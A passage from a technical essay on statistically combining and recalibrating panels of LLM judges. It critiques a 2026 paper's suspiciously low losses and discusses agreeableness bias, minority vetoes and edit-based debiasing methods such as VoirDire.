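The later judgments barely passed, and the improvement looked much the same in all three groups. The group that saw only classifications had received no information about uncertainty, so the cautious probabilities had probably taught people to be less certain in general rather than shown them which cells deserved less certainty. This evidence is fairly weak, since the authors had not preregistered the analysis and read the result off a graph without a statistical test. But the method applies directly to AI judges. If a new prompt improves a judge's calibration, an evaluator can recalibrate the old and new verdicts and see whether any difference in information remains.

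#### Scoring judges without labels

Both of these methods need labels. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier method, GEM, that was designed to work without them. GEM scores written judgments, such as reviews of research papers, by how much they help to predict another reviewer's text. A language model first rewrites the reviews in a standard style, so that shared phrasing does not raise the score. A language model then estimates the log-probability of the other review with and without the candidate's review, and the average difference estimates mutual information. In the paper's tests, padding a review with meaningless sentences raised the scores GPT-4o gave as an examiner but did not significantly raise the GEM scores.

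A theorem shows that if one reviewer is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, GEM will score it at least as high given enough data, apart from an allowance for errors in the language model's estimates. The theorem also assumes that the candidate and the other reviewer err independently given the paper. A higher GEM score does not necessarily mean a more informative reviewer, because GEM ranks every pair, including pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked.

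For such pairs, the ranking can depend on which other judge they are scored against. Suppose an evaluator scores the strict and lenient judges by their mutual information with a third judge whose errors are independent of theirs. If the third judge is also strict, the lenient judge scores 0.037 nats and the strict judge 0.031. If the third judge is lenient, the scores are reversed. Yet both judges carry the same amount of information about the label, 0.142 nats.

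## The claim tested on panels of 38 to 174 judges

Li's May 2026 paper also tests whether an evaluator who recalibrates should keep the whole panel, as the theorem seems to imply, or prune it to the most accurate judges. In practice, a large panel could do worse than its three or five best members because the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from labels.

Proposition 1 in the paper is the guarantee proved above, for log loss and the Brier score. The paper also proves a Calibrated Jury Theorem, which also covers judges that are usually wrong, and a bound on the expected loss of a fitted formula. Suppose one family of forecasting formulas contains another, and an evaluator fits a formula from the larger family whose expected loss is within ε of the best in that family. Its expected loss is then at most ε above that of the best formula in the smaller family.

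This bound would cover extra judges if the larger pipeline could learn to ignore them. The one-coin rule can't, because it weights each judge by that judge's accuracy alone. A judge that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of about 0.4 even if it only repeats what other judges have reported. A pipeline built on this rule may therefore get worse as the panel grows, so the advice to keep every judge needs separate evidence.

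### The design

Li uses four benchmarks in which every item has a known right answer.

| Benchmark | Items | Judges | Composition of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 32 judges supplied with the benchmark, 6 language models added by Li |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 100 reward models, 4 added language models |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 174 reward models |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 44 supplied evaluators, 9 added language models |

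The added judges include fairly old and small models, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Li added them to get a wider range of accuracy than the benchmarks provided. The 44 evaluators supplied with LLMBar come from a small number of base models run with different prompts. Each added judge received two answers in random order and had to name the better one. If a program could not extract a verdict from the judge's text, the combining rule skipped that judge for that item. The program could extract a verdict from only 54% of one LLMBar judge's responses.

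Li splits each benchmark at random into two halves and repeats this 100 times. Li uses one half, the calibration set, to estimate the accuracies for the one-coin rule and fit the recalibration map, and the other half to measure the loss. The main analyses use beta calibration with a light penalty on large parameters. The pruned panels consist of the 3, 5 or 10 judges with the highest accuracy on the calibration set, and go through the same steps as the full panel.

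### The published results

Before recalibration, the pruned panels do much better than the full one.

| Combining rule and panel | JudgeBench log loss | JudgeBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all judges | 0.568 | 70.4% | 0.348 | 90.2% |
| One-coin rule, all judges | 1.224 | 73.9% | 0.411 | 93.6% |
| One-coin rule, top 10 | 0.801 | 78.5% | 0.257 | 95.8% |
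| One-coin rule, top 5 | 0.589 | 79.3% | 0.214 | 95.9% |
| One-coin rule, top 3 | 0.501 | 80.3% | 0.200 | 95.7% |

On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss is 1.224, far worse than the 0.693 from always answering 0.5. The one-coin rule adds up the weights of 38 judges, many of them related, as if each brought new evidence, so the totals are extreme. The full panel gives its answer a probability of at least 90% on 87% of the items, and is right on only 78% of those.

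Beta calibration reverses the ranking. The last three columns give the log loss of each pruned panel minus that of the full panel, so a positive number means that keeping every judge gave the lower loss.

| Benchmark | Log loss of the full panel | Difference for the top 3 | Difference for the top 5 | Difference for the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.0157 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
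| RewardBench | 0.0057 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.0057 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 0.0115 | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

The full panel wins 11 of the 12 comparisons, each with a median p-value below 0.001 over the 100 splits. The largest gap is on RewardBench 2, where the log loss is 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top 5. The exception is LLMBar, where the top 10 do better than all 53 judges by 0.0007 nats. Li attributes this to two added judges with accuracies of 41% and 45%, and calls the result a tie. But the reported test statistic of −2.7 would normally count as a significant advantage for the top 10 in a two-sided test.

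Accuracy is a crude way to choose a panel, so Li also tries selection methods that take calibration into account. On a JudgeBench panel with one judge from each of nine model families, Li tests all 511 possible subsets. The subset that does best on the calibration half of the data scores 0.0189 on the other half, against 0.0188 for all nine judges. The full panels have too many subsets to test them all, so Li uses two kinds of search. One starts with no judges and adds up to 20. It does worse than the full panel on every benchmark, with 0.0107 against 0.0057 on RewardBench 2. The other starts from the full panel and removes judges one at a time. It ties with the full panel but keeps most of the judges, for example 158 of 174 on average.

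Redundancy within model families does not seem to explain the advantage either, since all 38 JudgeBench judges together do better than the nine representatives. Li also reports that the advantage does not depend on having many labels. On RewardBench, the full panel needs 75 labels to reach a log loss of 0.01, while the top 5 need more than 300.

Li does report one case in which extra judges hurt. Adding four small language models to the 174 reward models on RewardBench 2 slightly raised the one-coin pipeline's recalibrated loss. The same four judges helped when Li replaced the one-coin rule with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges agree and disagree. Li considers the original panel saturated because its loss was already close to 0.005, about the lowest the pipeline reached on any benchmark.

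From these results, Li recommends starting with every judge, recalibrating, and filtering out only judges that are mostly unreadable or reliably worse than chance.

### Perfect accuracy from a vote count

The recalibrated losses are suspiciously low. A log loss of 0.006 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 99.4% on every item. Yet the 32 judges supplied with JudgeBench are between 54% and 84% accurate, and the one-coin rule applied to all 38 judges on the panel is 73.9% accurate.

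The problem is easiest to see in the paper's simplest pipeline, which computes the share of judges that vote each way and passes this single number through beta calibration. Before calibration, majority vote is right on 70.4% of JudgeBench items. After calibration, the same vote shares give 100% accuracy. On RewardBench, accuracy rises from 90.2% to 100%.

Recalibration can improve accuracy somewhat. If a panel is too lenient, for example, requiring a larger vote share for "good" corrects some of its errors. But the map uses only the vote share, so items with the same share get the same forecast, and items with nearly the same share get similar ones. Accuracy could reach 100% only if vote shares separated the two labels perfectly, even though the majority is wrong on three items in ten.

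The more flexible maps, isotonic regression and beta calibration without a penalty, both have a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. This is −ln 0.999, the loss of a forecaster that is always right but has its probabilities capped at 0.999 by the program. Li calls these results overfitting and says that the maps have memorised the calibration set. But a map that has memorised the labels of one half of the items should do badly, not perfectly, on the other half.

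Isotonic regression almost certainly did not memorise the labels, even if the figure came from the calibration half itself. Its forecasts cannot decrease as the combined score rises, so if both labels occur, its loss can approach zero only when every item labelled 1 has a higher score than every item labelled 0. Judges of this quality are very unlikely to separate the labels completely on one benchmark, let alone four.

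### Why the labels are probably all the same

All of these results make sense if the data record whether each verdict was correct, rather than which answer the judge preferred. Every item's label is then "correct" (Y = 1), so a recalibration map that can add a constant to the score learns to output 1 whatever the judges report.

The benchmarks' own formats fit this explanation. In *RewardBench* (2024), each item has a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a reward model wins the item if it scores the chosen answer higher, so the natural record is a win or a loss. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain that most items have one correct answer among four, so a judge that picks at random is right 25% of the time. That benchmark has no answer A and answer B. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* archive stores each item's result on a scale from 0 to 1, with fractions for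 ties. For the judges added to JudgeBench and LLMBar, Li's appendix describes randomising the order of the answers and scoring a verdict as correct if it matches the side with the right answer.

A verdict in this form already contains the answer, because nobody can record whether a judge is correct on a new item without knowing which answer is right. The pipeline would then be solving a problem that no evaluator has. It would not need any judges to do so, because a forecast of 0.994 on every item would have a log loss of 0.006.

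Li's comparison of recalibration maps fits this explanation too. All the figures below are log losses for the full panel with the one-coin rule.

| Recalibration map | Can it learn to answer 1 every time? | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.219 | 0.411 | 0.560 | 0.777 |
| Temperature scaling | No | 0.545 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| Platt scaling | Yes | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.777 |
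| Beta calibration with a light penalty | Yes | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Beta calibration without a penalty | Yes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Every map that can learn a constant answer has a loss of 0.03 or less, except Platt scaling on LLMBar. The loss for temperature scaling is never below 0.22. Li argues that temperature scaling is too rigid to correct the asymmetric errors of the one-coin score. That could explain some of the gap, but not perfect accuracy.

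The failure of Platt scaling on LLMBar may have the same cause. Its loss there exactly equals the uncalibrated loss, and in a separate test with 20 to 150 labels, the two losses are equal on all four benchmarks. The fit probably failed and the program kept the original score. Common logistic-regression software stops with an error if all the labels are the same, which would produce this pattern. Li suggests instead that the scores vary too little, or that the method's two parameters underfit. But Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so a working fit should do about as well as temperature scaling, which improves the loss on the same labels.

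The same test casts doubt on Li's finding that about 30 labels are enough. With 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling have identical losses to three decimal places on every benchmark, for example 0.567 on JudgeBench. With 30 labels, beta calibration's loss falls to 0.018, while temperature scaling's is still 0.561. The identical losses suggest that the program used temperature scaling when it had too few labels, and that the loss fell because the program switched to a map that can learn a constant. Li instead attributes the drop to having enough data to determine beta calibration's three parameters.

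A breakdown of JudgeBench by difficulty suggests the same thing. Li divides the items into thirds by how much the judges agree. The uncalibrated log loss is 3.47 on the third with the least agreement and about 0.001 on the third with the most. If "agreement" meant that judges gave the same verdict, evenly split panels would tend to have scores near zero and moderate losses, and at least a few near-unanimous panels would be confidently wrong, with large losses. The reported losses make more sense if "agreement" was the share of judges that were correct, which is what averaging verdicts coded as correct or incorrect would give.

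Li checked for spurious results by replacing the true labels with random ones. The log loss rose to between 0.70 and 0.75, about what guessing would give, and Li concludes that the calibrator cannot extract signal from noise. But random labels are a mixture of 0s and 1s, so a constant answer no longer gives a low loss. The pipeline would therefore pass this check even if the original labels were all the same. Comparing the pipeline with a forecaster that ignores the judges and always reports the base rate would have revealed the problem, because that forecaster has a loss of zero when the labels are constant.

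All of this is an inference from the published tables and the description of the data. The verdict files, or the code that loads them, would show whether it is right. Results from other data are consistent with it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) entered every pair in both orders, which balances the labels. With a different, smaller panel, it reported log losses of 0.101 on RewardBench and 0.557 on LLMBar, compared with Li's 0.006 and 0.012.

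### What the recalibrated comparisons measured

If every label is 1, the optimal calibrated risk is zero for the full panel, the top 5 and a panel with no judges, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. The differences between Li's panels, however small their p-values, therefore can't measure how informative the judges are.

They probably reflect the penalty on large parameters, which keeps the forecasts just short of 1. A large panel has more extreme combined scores, so even small parameters can change its forecasts a lot. For example, if the parameter b in the beta formula is −0.3, the term b ln(1 − r) adds 6 to the log-odds of the forecast for an item with a combined score of 20. It adds only 1.2 for an item with a score of 4, which is more typical of a small panel. The full panel could have a lower loss for this reason alone.

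The subset searches and the comparison of model families use the same labels and the same kind of calibration, so they do not provide independent support. Li's finding that the choice of recalibration map matters more than the choice of combining rule does not provide it either. After beta calibration, every combining rule has a log loss between about 0.005 and 0.023, as one would expect if the fitted map's output depended little on the score.

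### A comparison that does not depend on the coding

The results for temperature scaling are still usable, because it cannot exploit constant labels. Suppose most judges are wrong about an item, and its score is −2 although its label is 1. No temperature can raise the probability of the correct label above 0.5. Platt scaling could add 7 to every score, which would raise that probability to 0.993.

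The loss after temperature scaling is the same whichever way the verdicts are recorded. Swapping the names of the two answers reverses the label and every verdict, so a score of s becomes −s. Since σ(−s/T) = 1 − σ(s/T), the right answer keeps the same probability. A base-rate term in the score would break this symmetry, but Li's scores do not seem to include one, because with constant labels it would have pushed the uncalibrated accuracy close to 100%, and the actual accuracy was 73.9%.

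On this measure, the pruned panels do better. On JudgeBench, the full panel has a log loss of 0.545 after temperature scaling, while the top 3 have 0.501 without any scaling. On RewardBench, the loss is 0.229 for the full panel and 0.200 for the top 3. The comparison favors the full panel because only its scores were recalibrated. Scaling the top 3 would probably lower their loss further, since a temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged and fitting would give a different value only if that value lowered the loss on the calibration set.

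These figures come from different tables in the paper, so they may be from different runs. But both tables include the unscaled full panel, whose loss is 1.224 in one and 1.219 in the other on JudgeBench, and 0.411 in both on RewardBench. Differences between runs therefore seem too small to explain the gaps.

The accuracies, which all come from one table, give the same ranking. If an evaluator knows how often a panel is right and assigns that probability to the panel's answer on every item, the log loss on JudgeBench would be h(0.739) = 0.574 for the full panel and h(0.803) = 0.496 for the top 3. On RewardBench, the losses would be 0.238 and 0.177. This method ignores all of the panel's information about which items are doubtful, so it may understate the value of a large panel. Temperature scaling keeps some of that information, but the full panel still has the higher loss on both benchmarks.

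The evidence from RewardBench 2 is unclear because the reported figures conflict. One table gives the unscaled full panel a log loss of 1.454, and another gives it 0.560. After temperature scaling, the full panel has a loss of 0.521 in the test with 150 labels and 0.363 in the comparison of maps. The unscaled top 3 judges have a loss of 0.520, so the scaled full panel is either about tied with them or clearly better, depending on which figures are right.

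These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible forecast from a panel's verdicts. The full panel's record on JudgeBench includes the verdicts of the top 3, so a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could use it to achieve a loss of 0.501 nats or less, apart from sampling error. Li's temperature-scaled pipeline had a loss of 0.545, so combining and recalibrating the verdicts added at least 0.044 nats.

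## A judge that is usually wrong, and judges with systematic biases

Li blames two judges with accuracies of 41% and 45% for the full panel's one loss, on LLMBar. In theory, though, a judge that is usually wrong can be as useful as one that is usually right. Suppose a judge is right on 30% of good items and 30% of bad items. Reversing all its verdicts produces a judge that is right on 70% of each, and reversing them again restores the original. Each judge is therefore a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem they are equally useful for every decision.

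The one-coin rule makes this reversal automatically, because the 30% judge's weight is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, compared with +0.847 for the 70% judge. The table adds one judge with independent errors to the 0.8 judge from the earlier examples.

| Accuracy of the added judge | Weight | Log loss of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| No judge added | – | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.487 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.447 |
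| 30% | −0.847 | 0.447 |

The 30% judge reduces log loss about four times as much as the 60% judge. A judge is worthless when it is right exactly half the time. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) likewise describes the worst human annotator as one who answers at random, rather than one who is always wrong.

According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that log-odds weights give the most accurate vote when voters err independently and their accuracies are known. Some voting rules don't allow negative weights. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers only positive weights, so that no voter effectively loses their vote. That makes sense for an election, but an evaluator doesn't need to preserve an AI judge's vote. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives an example with two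 experts, one right 60% of the time and the other 10%. Reversing the second expert's answers and ignoring the first expert gives 90% accuracy, compared with 60% for the first expert alone.

### The Calibrated Jury Theorem

Condorcet's classical jury theorem concerns voters who are usually right. Li's Calibrated Jury Theorem extends it to judges of any accuracy other than 50%. It assumes that half of the items are good, that the judges err independently given the label, and that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad items. If the evaluator knows the accuracies p₁, …, p_K, the error rate of the weighted vote is at most

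½ exp(−(C₁ + … + C_K)), where C_k = −½ ln(1 − (2p_k − 1)²).

To derive this, let x be a pattern of verdicts. The best guess is the label under which x is more likely, and it is wrong whenever the other label is true. Its error rate is therefore half the sum, over all patterns, of the smaller of P(x | good) and P(x | bad). The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

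error rate ≤ ½ Σ √(P(x | good) · P(x | bad)).

This sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of how much two distributions overlap. It is 1 if the verdicts are distributed identically for good and bad items, and 0 if no pattern of verdicts can occur under both labels. Because the errors are independent, a panel's coefficient is the product of its judges' coefficients. For a judge of accuracy p, each of the two verdicts contributes √(p(1 − p)), so the judge's coefficient is 2√(p(1 − p)) = √(1 − (2p − 1)²) = e^(−C).

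A judge that is right 30% of the time has a coefficient of 2√0.21 = 0.917 and a contribution C of 0.087. A 70% judge has the same values, because p(1 − p) is the same for both. A 60% judge contributes 0.020 and a 50% judge contributes nothing. With 27 independent judges that are each right 30% of the time, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 5%. The true rate is about 1.4%, so the bound is loose.

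Lowering the bound does not always reduce the error rate. Adding a 60% judge to the 80% judge lowers the bound from 0.400 to 0.392, but the error rate stays at 20%, as in the first worked example. The optimal calibrated log loss is at most ln 2 times the same coefficient, because h(p) is never more than ln 2 × 2√(p(1 − p)). Adding the 60% judge lowers this limit from 0.555 to 0.543.

### Reversing a judge or removing it

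Li nevertheless recommends removing any judge whose accuracy on the calibration set is more than two standard errors below one half. On LLMBar, with about 210 calibration labels, the cut-off would be near 43%. The rule would remove the 41% judge and keep the 45% judge, even though the 41% judge contributes about three times as much by Li's theorem.

Requiring two standard errors guards against sampling error. With only ten labels, a judge whose true accuracy is 55% will get four or fewer right about 26% of the time, and the one-coin rule will then reverse its votes even though they should count positively. But the judges below Li's cut-off are the ones whose weights are most likely to be negative, so if sampling error were the only concern, an evaluator could reverse them with more confidence than judges just below 50%.

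The better argument for removing the judge is that it may not stay wrong. An accuracy of 30% on a choice between two answers needs an explanation. The program that reads the verdicts may have swapped A and B, for example, or the calibration set may contain many items designed to mislead judges, like LLMBar's adversarial pairs. If someone later corrects the program, or the new items are more ordinary, the evaluator will be reversing good verdicts.

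Suppose an evaluator has only this judge and reverses it at full weight. If the judge is still right on 30% of the new items, log loss falls from the 0.693 of a coin-flip forecast to 0.611. If it is now right on 70%, log loss rises to 0.950. If the chance of such a change is more than about one in four, removing the judge is therefore better than reversing it at full weight. A smaller negative weight is better still. When the chance is just under one in four, a weight of −0.42 gives an expected log loss of 0.672, compared with 0.693 for either removing the judge or reversing it at full weight.

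Reversing the judge's verdicts is right when the evaluator understands why the judge is wrong and has reason to expect the same errors on new items. Removing the judge is right when the cause is unknown and could change, or when the panel uses a plain majority vote, which cannot give a judge negative weight. If the cause is a software fault, the evaluator should fix it.

### A judge that approves nearly everything

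A single accuracy figure cannot describe a judge whose error rates differ on good and bad items. Suppose 92.5% of outputs are good and a judge passes everything. Its accuracy is 92.5%, and the one-coin rule gives it a weight of 2.5, but its verdicts contain no information. In general, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an annotator is uninformative if its answers have the same distribution whatever the true label.

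Like the strict and lenient judges, such a judge needs two rates: the share of good outputs it passes, or *true positive rate* (TPR), and the share of bad outputs it fails, or *true negative rate* (TNR). A pass then adds ln(TPR/(1 − TNR)) to the log-odds that the output is good, and a fail adds ln((1 − TPR)/TNR), which is negative for a judge that passes good outputs more often than bad ones. For a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, a pass adds only 0.25 and a fail subtracts 1.83. If 92.5% of outputs are good, this judge is right on 90.7% of all outputs, so the one-coin rule adds 2.27 for a pass and subtracts 2.27 for a fail.

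| Forecast | Probability of "good" after a pass | Probability of "good" after a fail | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only, no judge | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.266 |
| One-coin rule with the base rate | 0.992 | 0.559 | 0.314 |
| Two error rates with the base rate | 0.940 | 0.664 | 0.249 |

Adding this judge makes the forecast worse than having no judge if the combining rule uses a single accuracy for it, but improves the forecast if the rule uses two error rates. The judge's information is the same in both cases, so the harm comes entirely from the combining rule. A recalibration map could repair the forecast here, because one judge produces only two scores. In a larger panel, one map has to correct the pass and fail weights of every judge at once.

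### Agreeableness bias in 14 language models

The error rates in this example come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then marked every comment from all 14 models as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid.

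Most judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, which the authors call *agreeableness bias*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8%. At the study's base rate, these figures imply an accuracy of about 81.5%, compared with 90.7% for the judge in the table. Yet Gemini's optimal log loss would be lower, at 0.242 against 0.249. Dropping the less accurate of the two would therefore remove the more informative one by this measure. Neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because a pass from Gemini is stronger evidence than a pass from the other judge, but a fail from Gemini is weaker evidence.

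More recent results suggest that the problem persists in some judges but not all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge in commercial use that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in an agent's conversations. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same accuracy, about 97%, but their leniency scores were 87% and 54%, respectively. The leniency score appears to be the share of a judge's errors that were too generous.

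#### The minority veto

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate each model's precision, the share of its comments that are valid. A single judge's estimate could be wrong by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 judges was wrong by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers recovered many missing verdicts. They then tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and raised the TNR from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. They chose the threshold of four using the human labels, and an appendix gives a larger error of 4.4 points on held-out data.

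The veto estimates precision much better than it identifies bad comments. Out of 1,000 comments of which 925 are valid, a veto with these rates would reject 42 valid comments and accept 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated precision is 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. If only 800 comments were valid, the veto would reject 36 valid comments and accept 138 invalid ones, and its estimate of 90.2% would be 10 points too high. A threshold that works for good models may therefore fail for a weaker one.

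Rejecting every comment that at least one judge flagged would still have missed some invalid comments, because all 14 judges passed the same 26% or 29% of them (the paper gives both figures). But unanimous agreement is informative, because all 14 judges also passed about 58% of the valid comments. A unanimous pass therefore reduces the probability that a comment is invalid from 7.5% to a little under 4%.

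#### The regression correction

The authors' second method estimates the judges' biases directly. If generator i has precision g, and judge j has a given TPR and TNR, the expected share of comments that the judge passes is

g · TPR + (1 − g) · (1 − TNR).

With 14 generators and 14 judges, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: one precision for each generator and two rates for each judge. The method fits the unknowns to the pass rates, with a penalty for values that differ from those measured on the labelled generators.

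Without labels, having more observations than unknowns is not enough to determine the generators' precisions. The formula is linear in g, so if every precision is shifted or stretched, the judges' rates can often be adjusted to give the same pass rates. For example, a pass rate of 94% fits both a flawless generator with a judge that rejects 6% of valid comments and a generator of 92.5% precision with the agreeable judge above. The largest error was 15.8 points with no labelled generators. With one, it matched that of the best voting rule, and with five it was 1.2 points.

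Part of this improvement comes from how the error was measured. With one labelled generator, the "maximum error" is the largest of the errors on the five remaining generators, but with five labelled, it is just the error on the one that remains. The method also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every generator, which may not be true. If the veto had its average error rates on GPT-4, it should have overestimated GPT-4's precision of 86.5% by more than 5 points, but its largest error on any generator was 2.8 points.

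For a single judge, solving the same equation for g gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it as

g = (pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The denominator is 0.21 for the agreeable judge, so an error of one point in its pass rate becomes almost five points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small. The correction also fails when one class has too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labels for estimating specificity (another name for the TNR), and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

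### Bias that depends on the item

Some judges are reliable on one kind of item and unreliable on another. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of short answers and 30% of long ones, half the answers are long, and half of each kind are good. An evaluator who does not record length finds that the judge is right 60% of the time.

| What the evaluator uses | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
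| The length alone | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| The verdict alone | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| The verdict and the length | 0.80 | 0.468 | 0.150 |

An evaluator who does record length can accept the judge's verdicts on short answers and reverse them on long ones. The log loss is then 0.468, the average of h(0.9) = 0.325 and h(0.3) = 0.611. This is lower than the 0.500 for a judge that is right on 80% of all items, because the evaluator also knows which forecasts are less certain.

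The guarantee holds in both cases, but the size of the gain depends on what the evaluator records. A change in the share of long answers would be a separate problem.

In this example, length is useless on its own but reduces log loss by 0.205 when combined with the verdict. A second judge that passes every long answer and fails every short one would supply the same information. This judge is right exactly half the time, so it gets no weight under the one-coin rule and its contribution is zero under the Calibrated Jury Theorem. But a joint table of both judges' verdicts would reach the full 0.468, because the second judge's verdict indicates when the first is likely to be wrong. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes independent errors.

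Recording the right feature helps only if the formula can use it. Li's pipeline has an optional step that adds item features to the log-odds, so that long answers can receive a higher or lower forecast than short ones. That would not help in this example, because long and short answers are equally likely to be good. The formula needs an *interaction*, which lets the weight of the verdict change with length.

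Features that signal reliability may also be hard to find. Li tested more than ten candidates, including language and fatigue, on six datasets of subjective preferences. On four datasets, even the best candidate changed log loss by no more than 0.0002, and on the other two it made the forecasts worse.

But AI judges do respond to surface features. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven of these cues on seven judges and nine benchmarks. For example, they labelled an answer as the work of GPT-4 or GPT-2, or added a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. Negative cues lowered scores considerably, while positive cues had a narrower effect. The researchers could also use a judge's internal activations to partly predict when a negative cue would lower its score. On three benchmarks not used to build the predictor, it ranked an affected judgment above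 an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. An evaluator with access to a judge's activations may therefore detect some biased verdicts without knowing in advance which feature caused them.

### Measuring bias by editing the answers

An evaluator can also measure a bias by changing the feature suspected of causing it and checking whether the judges' scores change. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses this approach in a method for combining judges. It edits the text in ways that should not affect its quality, such as shortening it without removing any facts, adding formatting, or swapping the order of two answers. Programs check that the edits meet set conditions, such as keeping every number. The same judges then score both versions.

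For each pair, the method records the vector Δ of changes in the judges' scores. It averages the products ΔΔᵀ over all pairs to get a matrix G, which describes how much each judge's score moves and which judges move together. It then uses G in two ways:

- It shrinks the part of the judges' scores that lies in the directions most affected by the edits. The new scores are x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.
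- It chooses weights for the judges that make the combined score vary a lot between items but little between an item and its edited version.

Shin and Sala prove that agreement between judges cannot replace such tests. In a simple model, each judge's score is the sum of a quality part and a bias part. Both factors are normally distributed with the same variance. Rotating the two directions into each other leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so we cannot tell which direction is quality, even from unlimited unlabelled scores. The edits help because they are meant to change only the bias.

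If quality and bias affect all the judges in the same way, the method shrinks the quality signal along with the bias. Edits that accidentally change quality also cause errors that more pairs cannot remove, as the paper's simulations show.

They tested the method with 11 judges on six datasets with numerical scores and with 20 judges on six datasets with two possible answers. All the judges were open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. VoirDire did better than every other combining method on 11 of the 12 datasets. These are its three largest gains and its one loss:

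| Dataset | Measure | Best other method | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| CivilComments | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |

The method uses labels to choose the types of edit and the settings, but not to create or score the edited pairs. The authors chose one configuration for each dataset using the validation data from five random splits. Some test items in one split were therefore validation items in another and helped to choose the configuration, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. The tests measure only absolute error and accuracy, so they do not show whether the combined scores would give better probabilities.

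The authors also varied the size of the panel, using 20 random orderings of the judges and refitting the method each time. Going from two judges to the full panel improved the results on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the six datasets with two possible answers, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 10 percentage points.

The exception was Review-5K, where the judges predict the average rating, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave a research paper. The mean absolute error rose from 1.598 with two judges to 1.862 with all 11. Blackwell's result also covers absolute error, so any increase beyond sampling error must come from how the method combines the scores.

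Shin and Sala do not explain the result, but the edits available for this dataset may partly explain it. Rewrites by a language model failed the check that every number stays the same, so the authors could use only mechanical changes to the text's structure. If the judges shared a bias towards something else, such as confident claims or fluent prose, these edits would not have revealed it, and adding more judges with that bias could have strengthened it in the combined score.

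## Five copies of a weak judge: how the combining rule can break the guarantee

Several causes may have contributed to the worse result with more judges on Review-5K. A constructed example can isolate one of them, the way a combining rule treats judges that repeat each other.

Suppose an evaluator has a judge that is right 80% of the time and adds five identical copies of a judge that is right 60% of the time. The 0.6 judge errs independently of the 0.8 judge. Half of the items are good, and each judge is equally accurate on good and bad items. The evaluator has unlimited labels and therefore knows every accuracy exactly. Six judges could produce 64 patterns of verdicts, but only four occur because the copies always agree.

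| 0.8 judge | Five copies | Share of items | True probability of "good" | One-coin score | One-coin probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.28 | 0.857 | 3.41 | 0.968 |
| Pass | Fail | 0.22 | 0.727 | −0.64 | 0.345 |
| Fail | Pass | 0.22 | 0.273 | 0.64 | 0.655 |
| Fail | Fail | 0.28 | 0.143 | −3.41 | 0.032 |

The true probabilities are the same as with a single 0.6 judge, because the other four copies add no information. The correct forecast therefore has a log loss of 0.487, compared with 0.500 for the 0.8 judge alone.

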